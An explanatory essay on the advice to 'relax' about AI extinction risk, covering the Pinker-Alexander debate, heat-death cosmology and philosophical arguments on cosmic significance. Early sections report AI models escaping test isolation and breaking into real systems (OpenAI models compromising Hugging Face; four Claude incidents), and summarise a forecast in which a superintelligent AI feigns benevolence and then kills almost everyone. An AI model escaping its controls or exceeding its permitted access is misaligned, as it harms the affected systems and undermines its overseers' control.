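# "Relax and enjoy the ride": equanimity about advanced AI risk and the argument from the heat death of the universe

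## What does it mean to "relax and enjoy the ride" about advanced AI?

"Relax and enjoy the ride" is an everyday reply to the warning that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control of the future. Elon Musk gave a version of it in July 2025, at the launch of Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI. He predicted that machines far smarter than people would most likely be good for humanity, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that they would be bad, as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025). If things went badly, Musk said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

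The phrase is a common saying with no founding text or author. Some people who use it add that the universe will end anyway, so an early end for humanity makes little difference in the long run. Musk did not go that far, and he was not entirely calm about AI. At the same event he called the speed of AI progress "in some ways a little terrifying", and Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* also reports that he described smarter-than-human AI as frightening. The advice is somewhat odd coming from him, since it suits a passenger and he owns one of the companies developing advanced AI.

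### Calm, inaction and indifference

The advice can mean calm (a state of mind without distress), inaction (a policy of doing nothing about the risk) or indifference (a judgement that the outcome does not matter). A person can hold any one of these without the others, but people often mix them up in conversation, and someone who hears a good reason for calm may come away believing in all three.

The security specialists in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, from September 2026, are calm without being indifferent. That July, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, declined to say what such incidents mean for the future of humanity. He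 said that so far they had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start.

People can favor inaction without being calm. In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker cited a 2013 poll of people in four English-speaking countries, in a passage that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* reproduces. Among those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that, with the outlook so bleak, people must concentrate on "looking after ourselves and those we love." These respondents were plainly not relaxed about what was coming, but they still endorsed a retreat into private life.

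Pinker used the poll to warn against constant talk of doom, asking why anyone would sacrifice anything to reduce the risk if humanity is finished. The figure covers only pessimists, so it cannot show that pessimism caused the retreat. His question also assumes that people who are told humanity is in danger will conclude that it is finished, but people warned of a one-in-ten chance of disaster still have good reason to try to prevent it.

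Pure indifference is harder to find. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward), comes nearest. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes a 2015 talk in which Sutton supposed that AI kills everybody, and asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He later said that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding and consciousness could go on without human bodies. So Sutton is indifferent to the end of the species but cares what comes after it. He also concludes that people should not resist being succeeded, which is a further step. Someone could agree with him about bodies and still worry about whether the machines will be conscious, and could spend a career trying to make sure that they are.

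The distinction matters because each reading needs different support. If worrying about AI ruins a person's sleep and changes nothing, that is a good reason for calm, but not for opposing a law on AI testing. Arguing for inaction requires showing that effort is useless or that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Arguing for indifference requires showing something about value, and even a successful argument might leave the dread in place, just as people who know the accident statistics can still be afraid of flying. *Equanimity*, the subject of most advice on living with worry, refers only to calm in the face of good or bad outcomes and does not by itself imply inaction.

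### Calm because the risk is small

Musk's remark also mixed two reasons for calm. He said that AI will most likely turn out well, which is a reason to be calm because the risk is small. He also said that he was reconciled to a bad outcome, and that kind of calm does not depend on how likely the outcome is.

The odds of AI wiping out humanity became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could do so before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of matching an AI's behavior to what humans want. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that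 Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities.

Hubinger's number is a personal judgement by someone close to the work, since there are no past cases to count. Axios conceded that outsiders cannot validate warnings of this kind. Critics responded within days. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus (2026) told readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, but he also insisted that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real.

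Pinker has argued for the small-risk position at greatest length. His main opponent is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction between one in five and one in three. Alexander coauthored *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI bides its time, cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people have become an obstacle. Pinker (2026) opens his long November essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, with that scene. He had already called most such scenarios "preposterous" in September, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, while accepting that AI has real dangers.

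Pinker has several reasons. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and he denies that intelligence is a quantity of power that can be increased without limit. However clever a system is, he holds, it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him tracing megalomania to natural selection in one species of primate. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice that awards points to both men, gives two more of his arguments. The first is that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, which Pinker regards as a form of insurance. The second is that numerical odds of extinction are, in his phrase, "moods with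 decimal points".

In October, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered the point about intelligence by extrapolating from past models. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. Improvement will level off eventually, but nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so just short of the human level. Alexander also recalled that in 2023 Pinker had pointed to simple questions that chatbots got wrong and doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Since then an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

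Alexander has much the stronger argument on whether AI will keep getting more capable, but it is less clear that he has answered the rest. A system can be brilliant at mathematics and still need slow experiments to design a weapon, and capability alone does not supply a motive. But the argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because a machine does not need a primate's ambition to do damage. Hall describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company at first mainly blamed its own operations, because faulty test setups had made the break-ins possible. After the fourth incident, it also blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Break-ins are far less serious than extinction, but they show models doing harm that their makers did not want, and nothing in Hall's account attributes this to a lust for power.

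The science writer Philip Ball rejects the extinction story on different grounds. He thinks arguing about probabilities already concedes too much. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, from October 2026, he contends that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. It could draw on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, and it faced journalists and politicians who were poorly equipped to question technologists. Ball argues that the builders present themselves as geniuses and their product as dangerous because geniuses made it. Reporters then repeat the warnings because they assume the people making the technology must know best.

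This probably helps explain why Coxon's posts caused such a stir when, as Ball points out, people had been making the same claims for years. But it is a weak reason to think the risk is small, because where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. People outside the AI companies also hold the belief. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Ball could reply that academics grew up on the same stories. That may be so, but showing that they are wrong would take evidence about AI itself, not only about where their beliefs came from.

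Uncertainty can also be a reason for calm. In *AI's "No Fate" Future*, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) considers the same warnings and concludes that nobody, insider or skeptic, knows what will happen, and that frightened readers should perhaps find this comforting. This is a fair answer to anyone who says doom is certain. But not knowing the odds doesn't make them low, and Siegler partly admits this when he asks whether creating self-improving AI by accident is "worth the risk".

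None of these skeptics recommends doing nothing. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and Pinker lists safeguards, including liability for harm. Anyone who quotes Pinker in support of inaction omits the policies he supports.

### Calm even if the risk is large

How likely AI is to kill everyone is an empirical question. Estimates should depend on evidence about what the systems can do, how they behave when they think nobody is watching, and how well people can correct them, not on reflections about the fate of the universe. If Pinker is right, people can relax without a philosophical argument. The other arguments for relaxing are meant to hold even if the risk is substantial, so they succeed only if they work on someone who accepts Hubinger's 10% estimate.

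An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Grace and colleagues asked in their survey about something close to this, which would include a world where people survive but AI systems permanently hold all the power. An outcome is *irreversible* if no later effort can undo it. Countries have rebuilt after terrible wars and plagues, and the survivors learned from them, but humanity could not rebuild after an existential catastrophe and so could not learn from the mistake.

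*Expected value* is a way of weighing uncertain outcomes by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and a 90% chance that it kills nobody, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 8 billion + 0.9 × 0, or 800 million. Neither outcome involves exactly 800 million deaths, but the figure lets us compare this risk with others. It also shows why a modest-sounding chance of a huge disaster can outweigh a smaller disaster that is certain to happen.

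A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which future benefits and harms count for less than present ones. At a rate r, a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)^t as much as the same harm today. At 3% a year, a death a century from now counts for about one nineteenth as much as a death this year. People have long disagreed about whether anyone should discount lives just because they come later, and the answer greatly affects how much the far future can matter.

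The last two terms concern whose interests count. A *person-affecting view*, in the simple form relevant here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal view* also counts those of people who might come to exist. Suppose an AI hurt nobody directly but made everyone infertile. Everyone alive would live out a normal lifespan, and then there would be no more people. On the person-affecting view, the loss consists of the grief and loneliness of the living, and their old age with no younger people to help. On the impersonal view, the loss also includes all the lives that would have followed, which could outnumber the living many times over.

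People offer five main grounds for relaxing in the face of a substantial risk:

- The cosmic end: the universe will eventually run down into heat death, a state with no usable energy left to drive any process, so humanity is going to end whatever happens with AI.
- Other disasters: if AI does not finish humanity, then a nuclear war, a pandemic or something that nobody has thought of probably will, so removing one danger gains little.
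- Personal mortality: everyone alive today will die anyway, and advanced AI might greatly extend their lives, so a dangerous gamble could be worth taking for them, a line of thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom pursued in a 2026 paper.
- Lack of control: a few companies and governments will decide how this goes, so the worry and effort of everyone else are wasted.
- Worthy successors: if AI systems replace humans but carry on what was valuable about them, then their taking over is not a tragedy.

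These arguments support different conclusions. The eventual end of the universe and the prospect of worthy successors are arguments for indifference, or something near it. People who appeal to other disasters or to personal mortality usually grant that the outcome matters, but dispute how much there is to lose and who stands to lose it. Lack of control supports inaction, and perhaps calm, but doesn't make the catastrophe any less bad. People with a good deal of control also argue that they lack it. Axios reported in September 2026 that the leading AI companies were going "full speed ahead" while all but begging for regulation or a global pause, because a company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

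## What is the heat death of the universe, and when would it come?

The argument from heat death starts from a prediction physicists have made since the 1850s, that the universe will run out of usable energy. The most widely accepted model of cosmology still suggests that it will. The dates are so remote that they are written as powers of ten. For example, 10^14 years is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, or a hundred trillion years.

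### Entropy and the second law

A hot cup of coffee cools until it matches the room, and it never draws heat from the air to warm up again. Azarian's essay *Life Need Not Ever End*, in the magazine Noema, uses this example to introduce an observation the French engineer Sadi Carnot made about steam engines in the early 1800s. Heat flowing from something hot to something cold can push a piston, but no engine turns all of that heat into work, because some always escapes into the surroundings. Once the coffee and the room reach the same temperature, all the energy still exists, but it can no longer do work.

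In 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius coined the word *entropy* for a measure of the energy in a system that can no longer do work. According to the *second law of thermodynamics*, entropy tends to increase in a closed system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings.

Ludwig Boltzmann later explained the law by counting arrangements of particles. In his formula, S = k ln W, the entropy S depends on W, the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside (k is a constant). Suppose a box holds 100 gas molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or the right half. There are 2^100 ways to distribute them, or about 10^30. Only one of these puts all the molecules on the left, while about 10^29 split them evenly. Random motion therefore spreads the gas out, and in practice never gathers it up again. A cup of coffee contains trillions of trillions of molecules,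 so it is far less likely to reheat itself.

Living things can build order and maintain it for years without violating this because they are not closed systems. As Azarian explains, following the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, organisms take in usable energy, most of it originally from the Sun, and give off heat. They can do this only while the supply of usable energy lasts.

### How extinction came to look inevitable

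In April 1852 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, presented Edinburgh's Royal Society with a short paper, *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*. Much of it is about steam engines. Kelvin calculated that even in the best of them, at least three quarters of the work spent on friction is lost permanently. He then concluded more broadly that mechanical energy tends to dissipate everywhere in the material world, that no inanimate process can fully restore it, and that living things probably can't either. He also concluded that within a finite time the Earth must become unfit for human beings as they are now, unless something happens that the known laws of nature rule out.

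Kelvin's conclusion was only about the Earth. BRANCH's *On a Universal Tendency in Nature*, an entry in an online history of the nineteenth century, credits Hermann von Helmholtz with elaborating the idea of heat death in 1854. If the universe is a closed system, its usable energy must run down just as the coffee's does, and no life anywhere can outlast the supply. Ten years after his paper, however, Kelvin wrote that universal rest and death would follow only if the universe were finite, and he could not conceive of a limit to the matter in it.

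Many others took the conclusion hard. The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who had built a system on the idea that the cosmos progresses toward greater complexity, heard about it from the physicist John Tyndall in 1858. In his reply, quoted by Azarian, Spencer wrote that the news had left him "staggered" and out of spirits for days.

Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, argues that the second law changed how people in the West thought about extinction. For most of Western history, almost everyone thought humanity was indestructible. Some ancient Greeks believed that people would disappear, but only until the next turn of a cosmic cycle, and Christians expected humanity to survive the end of the world. Before Kelvin's paper, writers had begun to imagine a world without people, including Lord Byron in his 1816 poem *Darkness* and Mary Shelley in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*. They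 presented extinction as a possibility, but after the 1850s it looked certain. In 1903 Bertrand Russell wrote that "the whole temple of Man's achievement must inevitably be buried" in the ruins of the universe, and Torres thinks a vague sense of inevitable doom hung over intellectual life in those years.

Russell's generation also had reason to think the end was fairly close. Kelvin had estimated that people could not count on the Sun's light for many million years longer, unless it had some unknown source of energy. Nuclear fusion turned out to be such a source, and it will keep the Sun shining for far longer than that.

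### The timetable

The Earth should be able to support life for about another billion years, a figure Nick Bostrom has used to estimate how many people could still live here. Several billion years after that, the Sun will swell into a red giant and may vaporize the planet. The universe will outlast both events, and people could still live elsewhere if they had learned to travel between stars.

In *A Dying Universe* (1997), the astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin worked out what would happen if the known laws of physics continue to hold. Small stars are the most common and the longest-lived. A star lasts very roughly 10^10 × M^(−α) years, where M is its mass compared with the Sun's and α is between 3 and 4 for small stars. At the lower value, a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass lasts 10^13 years, a thousand times as long as the Sun. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80% of stars that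 have ever formed have barely begun to age.

Ordinary star formation will stop at around 10^14 years, when galaxies run out of gas, and the smallest stars will burn out at about the same time. Occasionally, two brown dwarfs, objects too small to shine as stars, will collide and form a new star. By about 10^19 years, most dead stars will have drifted out of the galaxy. These include white dwarfs, the cooling remains of stars like the Sun, and neutron stars, which are much denser.

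The fate of these remnants depends on whether protons, one of the building blocks of atoms, eventually decay. Nobody knows whether they do, because experiments have only established a minimum lifetime. If protons do decay, Adams and Laughlin expect this at around 10^37 years, and planets and white dwarfs would be gone by about 10^39 years. Only black holes would then be left, and they slowly lose mass through Hawking radiation, a faint leak of particles. A black hole with the mass of a star takes about 10^65 years to evaporate, and the largest would be gone by about 10^100 years. After that, little would remain except stray particles and light of extremely long wavelength.

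If protons don't decay, white dwarfs could last far longer. An earlier estimate put their maximum lifetime at 10^1100 years, which Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) reduced to about 10^78 years in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants from gravitational pair production*. In the usual account of Hawking radiation, pairs of particles constantly appear and vanish in empty space, but near the edge of a black hole, one particle of a pair sometimes escapes. Falcke and colleagues calculate that strong gravity can separate such pairs even without a black hole's edge, which would mean that every dense object slowly evaporates.

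In this calculation, an object's lifetime is proportional to its density raised to the power −3/2. Neutron stars would last about 10^68 years. The example white dwarf is roughly nine million times less dense, so it would last about 27 billion times as long. The Moon would last about 10^89 years if nothing else destroyed it first.

These figures are upper limits, and Falcke and colleagues say there is little hope of ever confirming the effect in large objects. Other physicists dispute the method, and *Inconsistency with De Sitter Spacetime in a New Approach to Gravitational* (2023) challenges it for de Sitter spacetime, an empty universe whose expansion keeps accelerating. The dispute hardly matters for the argument about AI, because the remnants outlast the stars by an immense margin either way.

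The phrase "heat death" can also mislead. Scientific American describes a state in which everything is at exactly the same temperature and nothing ever happens. Adams and Laughlin call this *classical heat death*, and they point out that a universe that keeps expanding also keeps cooling, so it never settles at one temperature. It can still reach what they call *cosmological heat death*, in which entropy stops rising and no process can do any work. They wrote just before astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up. That discovery restores part of the classical picture, because empty space in an accelerating universe has a temperature of about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, and cooling stops there.

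### Galaxies moving out of reach

The accelerating expansion of the universe will limit what any civilization can do long before heat death. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) compares galaxies to marks on a rubber band. Gravity holds each local cluster together, but the space between clusters stretches, and under the standard cosmological model, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. A light signal that leaves Earth today will get closer to some distant galaxies but never reach others, because the distance ahead of it grows faster than the light can cross it.

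The boundary is now about 16.5 billion light years away. We can see much farther, to 46.4 billion light years, because the light now arriving set out when everything was closer together. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the region we could ever affect is (16.5/46.4)^3 of the region we can see, or less than 5%. This smaller region contains roughly 20 billion galaxies. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field photograph are already past the boundary, and nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today.

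About three more galaxies move out of reach each year, which is only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. By Ord's estimate, a civilization that waited a million years before setting out would lose 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached, and one that waited a billion years would lose about 20%. In roughly 150 billion years, our Local Group of 55 galaxies will be cut off from all the others. But its stars would keep shining for trillions of years, and Ord thinks that most of the lives a long-lasting civilization could support might come after the group is cut off.

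### Could the prediction be wrong?

All of this assumes that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Recent results from two large sky surveys, the Dark Energy Survey and the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), suggest that it may be changing. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possible futures in light of the DESI results:

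- Dark energy could recover its strength and tear everything apart in a "Big Rip".
- It could fade almost to zero while staying positive, so that neither a rip nor a collapse occurs.
- It could become negative, in which case the expansion would reverse and the universe would collapse in a "Big Crunch".

Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, estimate when the last possibility, a collapse, would happen. They explain the survey results with a model that combines a very light hypothetical particle, the axion, with a constant background energy, which they find is probably negative. With their best-fitting values, the universe would collapse when it is 33 billion years old. It is now 13.8 billion years old, so it would have about 19 billion years left, and most of its small stars would still be burning at the end. This is one model fitted to measurements that may change, but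 it shows that heat death is not certain and that the end could come far sooner than the standard timetable implies.

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that life could survive forever on a finite store of energy by slowing down as the universe cools. "There's no automatic death as the universe gets cold," he said in an interview with Web of Stories. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, so later thoughts can use less energy than earlier ones. If each thought uses half as much energy as the one before, an endless series uses no more than twice the energy of the first, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2.

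Dyson's plan requires a universe that keeps cooling, but a universe whose expansion accelerates eventually stops cooling. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit then stops falling too. Ord adds that some schemes for endless life require structures that grow without limit, whereas acceleration limits how large a structure can be and still hold together. He thinks Dyson's plan might still work if dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman are more pessimistic, concluding in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that eternal life is implausible in any universe.

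Azarian's essay makes a different case for optimism, concluding that complexity might go on growing forever. The second law comes from experiments on systems with clear boundaries, and an expanding universe may not have any. In the 1960s the cosmologist David Layzer argued that expansion raises the maximum possible entropy faster than the actual entropy rises. On this view, entropy never reaches its maximum, so there are always differences in energy for life to exploit.

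The gap that Layzer described rules out classical heat death, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find usable energy. A universe can be far from its maximum entropy while everything in it is spread too thinly to use, and with constant dark energy each isolated group of galaxies has only a finite amount of matter to draw on. Azarian answers that energy may not be conserved in the universe as a whole. Ord notes that dark energy would dwarf every other source if someone could extract it. Nobody has shown how to do so, so although physics hasn't ruled out endless life, it doesn't support the idea either.

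### Cosmic dates and AI forecasts

Forecasts about superintelligence are much less certain than the lifetimes of stars, and skeptics such as Pinker may be right to doubt them. But a ten-year forecast that is too short by a factor of ten still puts superintelligence only a century away. If the time until ordinary star formation ends were one year, a decade would last about three millionths of a second. Even the Big Crunch that Luu and colleagues describe is nearly two billion times as far away as the end of the next decade. Whether such a distant end takes anything away from the present is a question about value that can't be settled by dates alone.

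| Event | Years from now | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI kills almost everyone (2030) | less than 10^1 | One ending of *AI 2027* |
| End of the decade in which AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone | 10^1 | Hubinger's personal estimate |
| Earth can no longer support life | 10^9 | Figure used by Bostrom |
| Big Crunch, if dark energy becomes negative | 2 × 10^10 | Luu and colleagues |
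| Other galaxy groups are out of reach | 1.5 × 10^11 | Ord |
| Ordinary star formation ends | 10^14 | Adams and Laughlin |
| Protons decay, if they decay at all | 10^37 | Adams and Laughlin |
| Neutron stars evaporate, at the latest | 10^68 | Falcke and colleagues |
| White dwarfs evaporate, at the latest | 10^78 | Falcke and colleagues |
| The last black holes evaporate | 10^100 | Adams and Laughlin |

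## Does an eventual end make present events unimportant?

The novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis made the argument from the end of the universe in his 1948 essay *On Living in an Atomic Age*. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities three years earlier, and many of his readers feared that the next war would destroy civilization. Lewis wanted to calm them, and he gave two different reasons, that they were going to die anyway and that the universe would eventually end.

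### Lewis and the sinking ship

Lewis told his readers to live as they would have lived in the sixteenth century, when plague came to London almost every year, or in the Viking age, when raiders might land any night and cut their throats. Even before scientists invented the bomb, he argued, all his readers were going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and the bomb only added one more way to die. He wanted people to pull themselves together and, if the bomb came, to be working, teaching, listening to music or bathing the children when it did, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

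Lewis expected the objection that people have always died, but the bomb might put an end to civilization itself. He answered by asking what his readers had thought would happen to civilization in the end. The Earth will not stay habitable, the suns will run down, and life will disappear from the universe with nobody left to remember it. Nature, he wrote, is "a sinking ship". Bombs might shorten humanity's time, but even billions of years would be so brief beside the dead time before and after them that he could not "feel excited" about losing some.

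Someone later reposted the essay online for people worried about AI. In an introductory note, they disagreed with Lewis's religious views but called the first three paragraphs prescient and helpful. Those paragraphs contain only the point about personal death and the advice to get on with living. Lewis discusses the end of the universe after them, so this recommendation of calm did not rely on cosmology.

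That was a sensible place to stop, because the first step of the essay is much better than the second. Lewis was right that a new danger doesn't oblige anyone to live in dread. But when we die still matters, even though death is certain. A woman who would have died at eighty loses fifty years if a car crash kills her at thirty, which is why people wear seat belts. And the fact that each person will die doesn't imply that humanity will die out soon, since new people have always replaced the old.

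One reader of the repost accepted what Lewis said about individual deaths but objected to what he said next. The reader wrote that if something wipes humanity out thousands or millions of times sooner than it would otherwise have ended, that is "a difference of considerable importance". Those numbers are too low, because the Earth should support life for another billion years, a hundred million times as long as the next decade, and stars will go on forming for far longer.

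In one possible future, AI kills everyone ten years from now. In another, humanity survives and dies out after another million years. The two futures differ by about a million years of human life. The universe runs down in both, so its heat death can't be a reason to prefer one to the other, or to think them equally good.

The end of the universe could still matter indirectly if it made those million years worthless even before it happened, and some people have thought that it does. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, quotes an 1898 letter in which the novelist Joseph Conrad called the fate of a humanity condemned to perish "not worth troubling about". He also quotes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, who holds that if there is no God and humanity will die out, "it makes no ultimate difference whether it ever did exist".

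Lewis himself was more careful. He granted that whether people hasten the end concerns everybody very much. He wrote that even on a ship certain to sink eventually, nobody would be indifferent to news that the boiler might blow up now. He claimed only that passengers who already knew the ship was sinking would be less desperate about the boiler than those who had imagined the ship might arrive somewhere.

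The idea that an eventual end makes present events unimportant is plausible for a ship that will sink within the hour, but much less plausible for one that will stay afloat for a hundred trillion years while generations of passengers live full lives on board. Every ship ends up on the seabed or in a scrapyard, but that doesn't make an exploding boiler less alarming to its passengers.

Lewis wanted to show his readers that they could not make peace with the cosmic end. If nature is all there is, he argued, people can kill themselves, have as good a time as possible, or defy the universe and live by human values anyway. He rejected suicide, and thought the pleasure-seeker would find little left to enjoy, since nobody can be properly in love while remembering that the beloved is a passing arrangement of atoms. He thought defiance was much the best of the three but would also fail, because in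 a purely natural world the defier's standards are as accidental as everything else. Lewis found this unbelievable, and concluded that nature is not all there is and that human beings are spirits who come from somewhere else.

Lewis's essay therefore offers weak support to anyone who wants to dismiss concern about extinction without believing in God. Lewis presented the bleak picture to make people reject it. He also concluded that people should never put survival first, even the survival of the species, and should want it only by "honourable and merciful means". That rules out doing terrible things to save humanity, but it allows trying to save it by decent means.

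The religious part of Lewis's argument also doesn't depend on how long the universe has left. Kahane points out that if a purely natural world had no room for real value, it would have none even if the universe were the size of a matchbox or had begun five minutes ago. By the same reasoning, it would have none if it lasted forever. If Lewis was right about atoms and meaning, a natural universe would lack meaning because it is made only of atoms, whether or not it ends in heat death.

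### Must anything matter in a million years?

A more everyday version of the thought is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel (1971) replied in *The Absurd* that, if so, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that what we do now will no longer matter then.

Nagel, an American philosopher, had several other replies to go with this one:

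- Suppose that what we do now *were* going to matter in a million years. If its mattering now is not enough to give it a point, it is hard to see how mattering later would help.
- To know that somebody's happiness today will not matter in a million years, in the sense that counts, you would already have to know that it doesn't matter at all. So the remark assumes what it is supposed to prove.
- Reasons come to an end within life. Someone who takes an aspirin for a headache, or stops a child from putting a hand on a hot stove, needs no further purpose to make the act worthwhile.

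The philosopher John Danaher examined these replies in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Revisiting Nagel on the Absurdity of Life (Part One)* (2013), and found the famous one weaker than it looks. His first objection is that "matter" is vague. If it means "have some effect", the premise is probably false, because most of what people do will leave some trace on the future. If it means "have some significance for how we live", Nagel's step from the present to the future fails. People constantly take the future into account when deciding what to do, and Danaher sees no reason why they couldn't also consider the state of the universe in a million years.

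He also suspects Nagel of begging the question. Someone depressed by the distant future thinks that what happens then matters now, and Nagel appears to deny this without argument.

Danaher is right about this. A person might have no power over what happens in a million years and still reasonably hope that somebody is happy then. So the fact that what we do will not matter to the distant future doesn't mean that the distant future cannot matter to us.

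His other criticism is that Nagel shows only that lasting importance is not *sufficient* for a meaningful life, since a pointless activity doesn't acquire a point by going on forever. Lasting importance might still be *necessary*. Perhaps a meaningful life requires lasting importance plus something else. That would answer Nagel's question about how later importance could help, since it would meet one of the two requirements.

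This leaves a gap, although the examples of the aspirin and the hot stove fill much of it. Anyone who thinks an act needs lasting importance to have a point must either say that it was pointless to pull the child's hand away or explain why this act is an exception. If sparing one child a burn is an exception, it is hard to deny that saving eight billion people from death is one too. Danaher accepts this part of Nagel's case.

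Extinction is also a problem for the original remark. Most things, such as today's quarrels and elections, will not matter in a million years because their effects will have faded, but the effects of an irreversible catastrophe do not fade. If humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years, then whether it survives this century will make an enormous difference to what the world is like at the end of that time. To find a date at which it makes no difference, the person who wants to relax has to choose a much later one, when no life could have existed anyway. By then there will be nobody for anything to matter to, and it is unclear why we should judge present events from the standpoint of that date rather than our own.

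Nagel still thought life absurd, but for a different reason: people cannot help taking their lives seriously, yet they can always step back and see that everything they are serious about is open to doubt. He thought that talk of human smallness and eventual extinction was a metaphor for this backward step. He recommended neither agony nor defiance. In his view, people who have taken the step must return to their lives, and they do so with a seriousness now "laced with irony".

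Nagel's irony is a kind of calm that some people worried about AI may find useful. It doesn't support doing nothing, since a person who views life with this irony still takes aspirin for a headache.

### Feeling small in a large universe

For Nagel, then, talk of our smallness is a metaphor. Kahane, an Oxford philosopher, takes the feeling behind it more literally. He explains it by distinguishing value from *significance*. A thing has value if it is good or bad, and significance if that value is large enough, compared with everything else in view, to deserve attention.

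Pain is equally bad whether the universe is small or vast, and whether humanity has ten years left or ten billion. But how much attention it deserves depends on what else is happening. Someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident should not fret about a stain on their suit, even though the stain is as bad as it was before.

Significance therefore tends to shrink as the view widens. In Kahane's example, an incident that fills many pages of the *Didcot Gazette* might get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. If we extend the series to a history of the universe, it seems that even the worst human tragedy would not merit a mention.

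Kahane thinks the mistake lies in this last step. A local story drops out of the national history because other events crowd it out. But the universe beyond the Earth is, as far as anyone knows, almost entirely empty, and what it does contain is mostly gas, rock and fire. Nobody is harmed when a lifeless planet explodes. One person's agony might go unnoticed among many fellow sufferers, but if she is the only one suffering, the size of the room she is in makes no difference.

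Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, put the point into two formulas. People who feel crushed by the night sky are in effect using the first:

significance of an event = value of the event ÷ size of the universe

He asks us to imagine a universe the size of a football field that contains nothing except a child whom someone is torturing. If we shrink that universe to the size of a bedroom, the formula makes the torture far more significant, which is absurd. The sensible comparison is between like and like:

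significance of an event = value of the event ÷ value of everything in the universe

If a child is the only victim, that child's share of the total suffering is 1, whatever the size of the universe. If ten thousand children are suffering equally, each child's share is 1/10,000.

Lewis made the first mistake with time instead of space. He divided human history by the "oceans of dead time" around it and got a number too small to care about. But dead time contains nothing good or bad, so it doesn't belong in the calculation, just as the empty parts of the football field don't.

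Under the second formula, if there is no intelligent life anywhere else, humans and the other animals on Earth may be the only things of value in the universe. Humanity would then have immense significance because the universe contains so little else of value. Kahane adds that rarity may also increase our value, just as a broken antique statue is worth more if it is the only one of its kind. He concludes that being alone would give our efforts to avert disaster "a cosmic urgency".

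Craig and Lewis thought that people need God for their lives to count for something in the end. Kahane replies that we would count for almost nothing next to a being of infinite value, so humanity can be the most important thing in the universe only if God does not exist.

Kahane stresses that nobody knows whether we are alone in the universe. If it is full of other civilizations, our share of the total is smaller and our extinction matters less from the cosmic point of view. He also concedes that each of us is already insignificant as an individual, since there are billions of other people.

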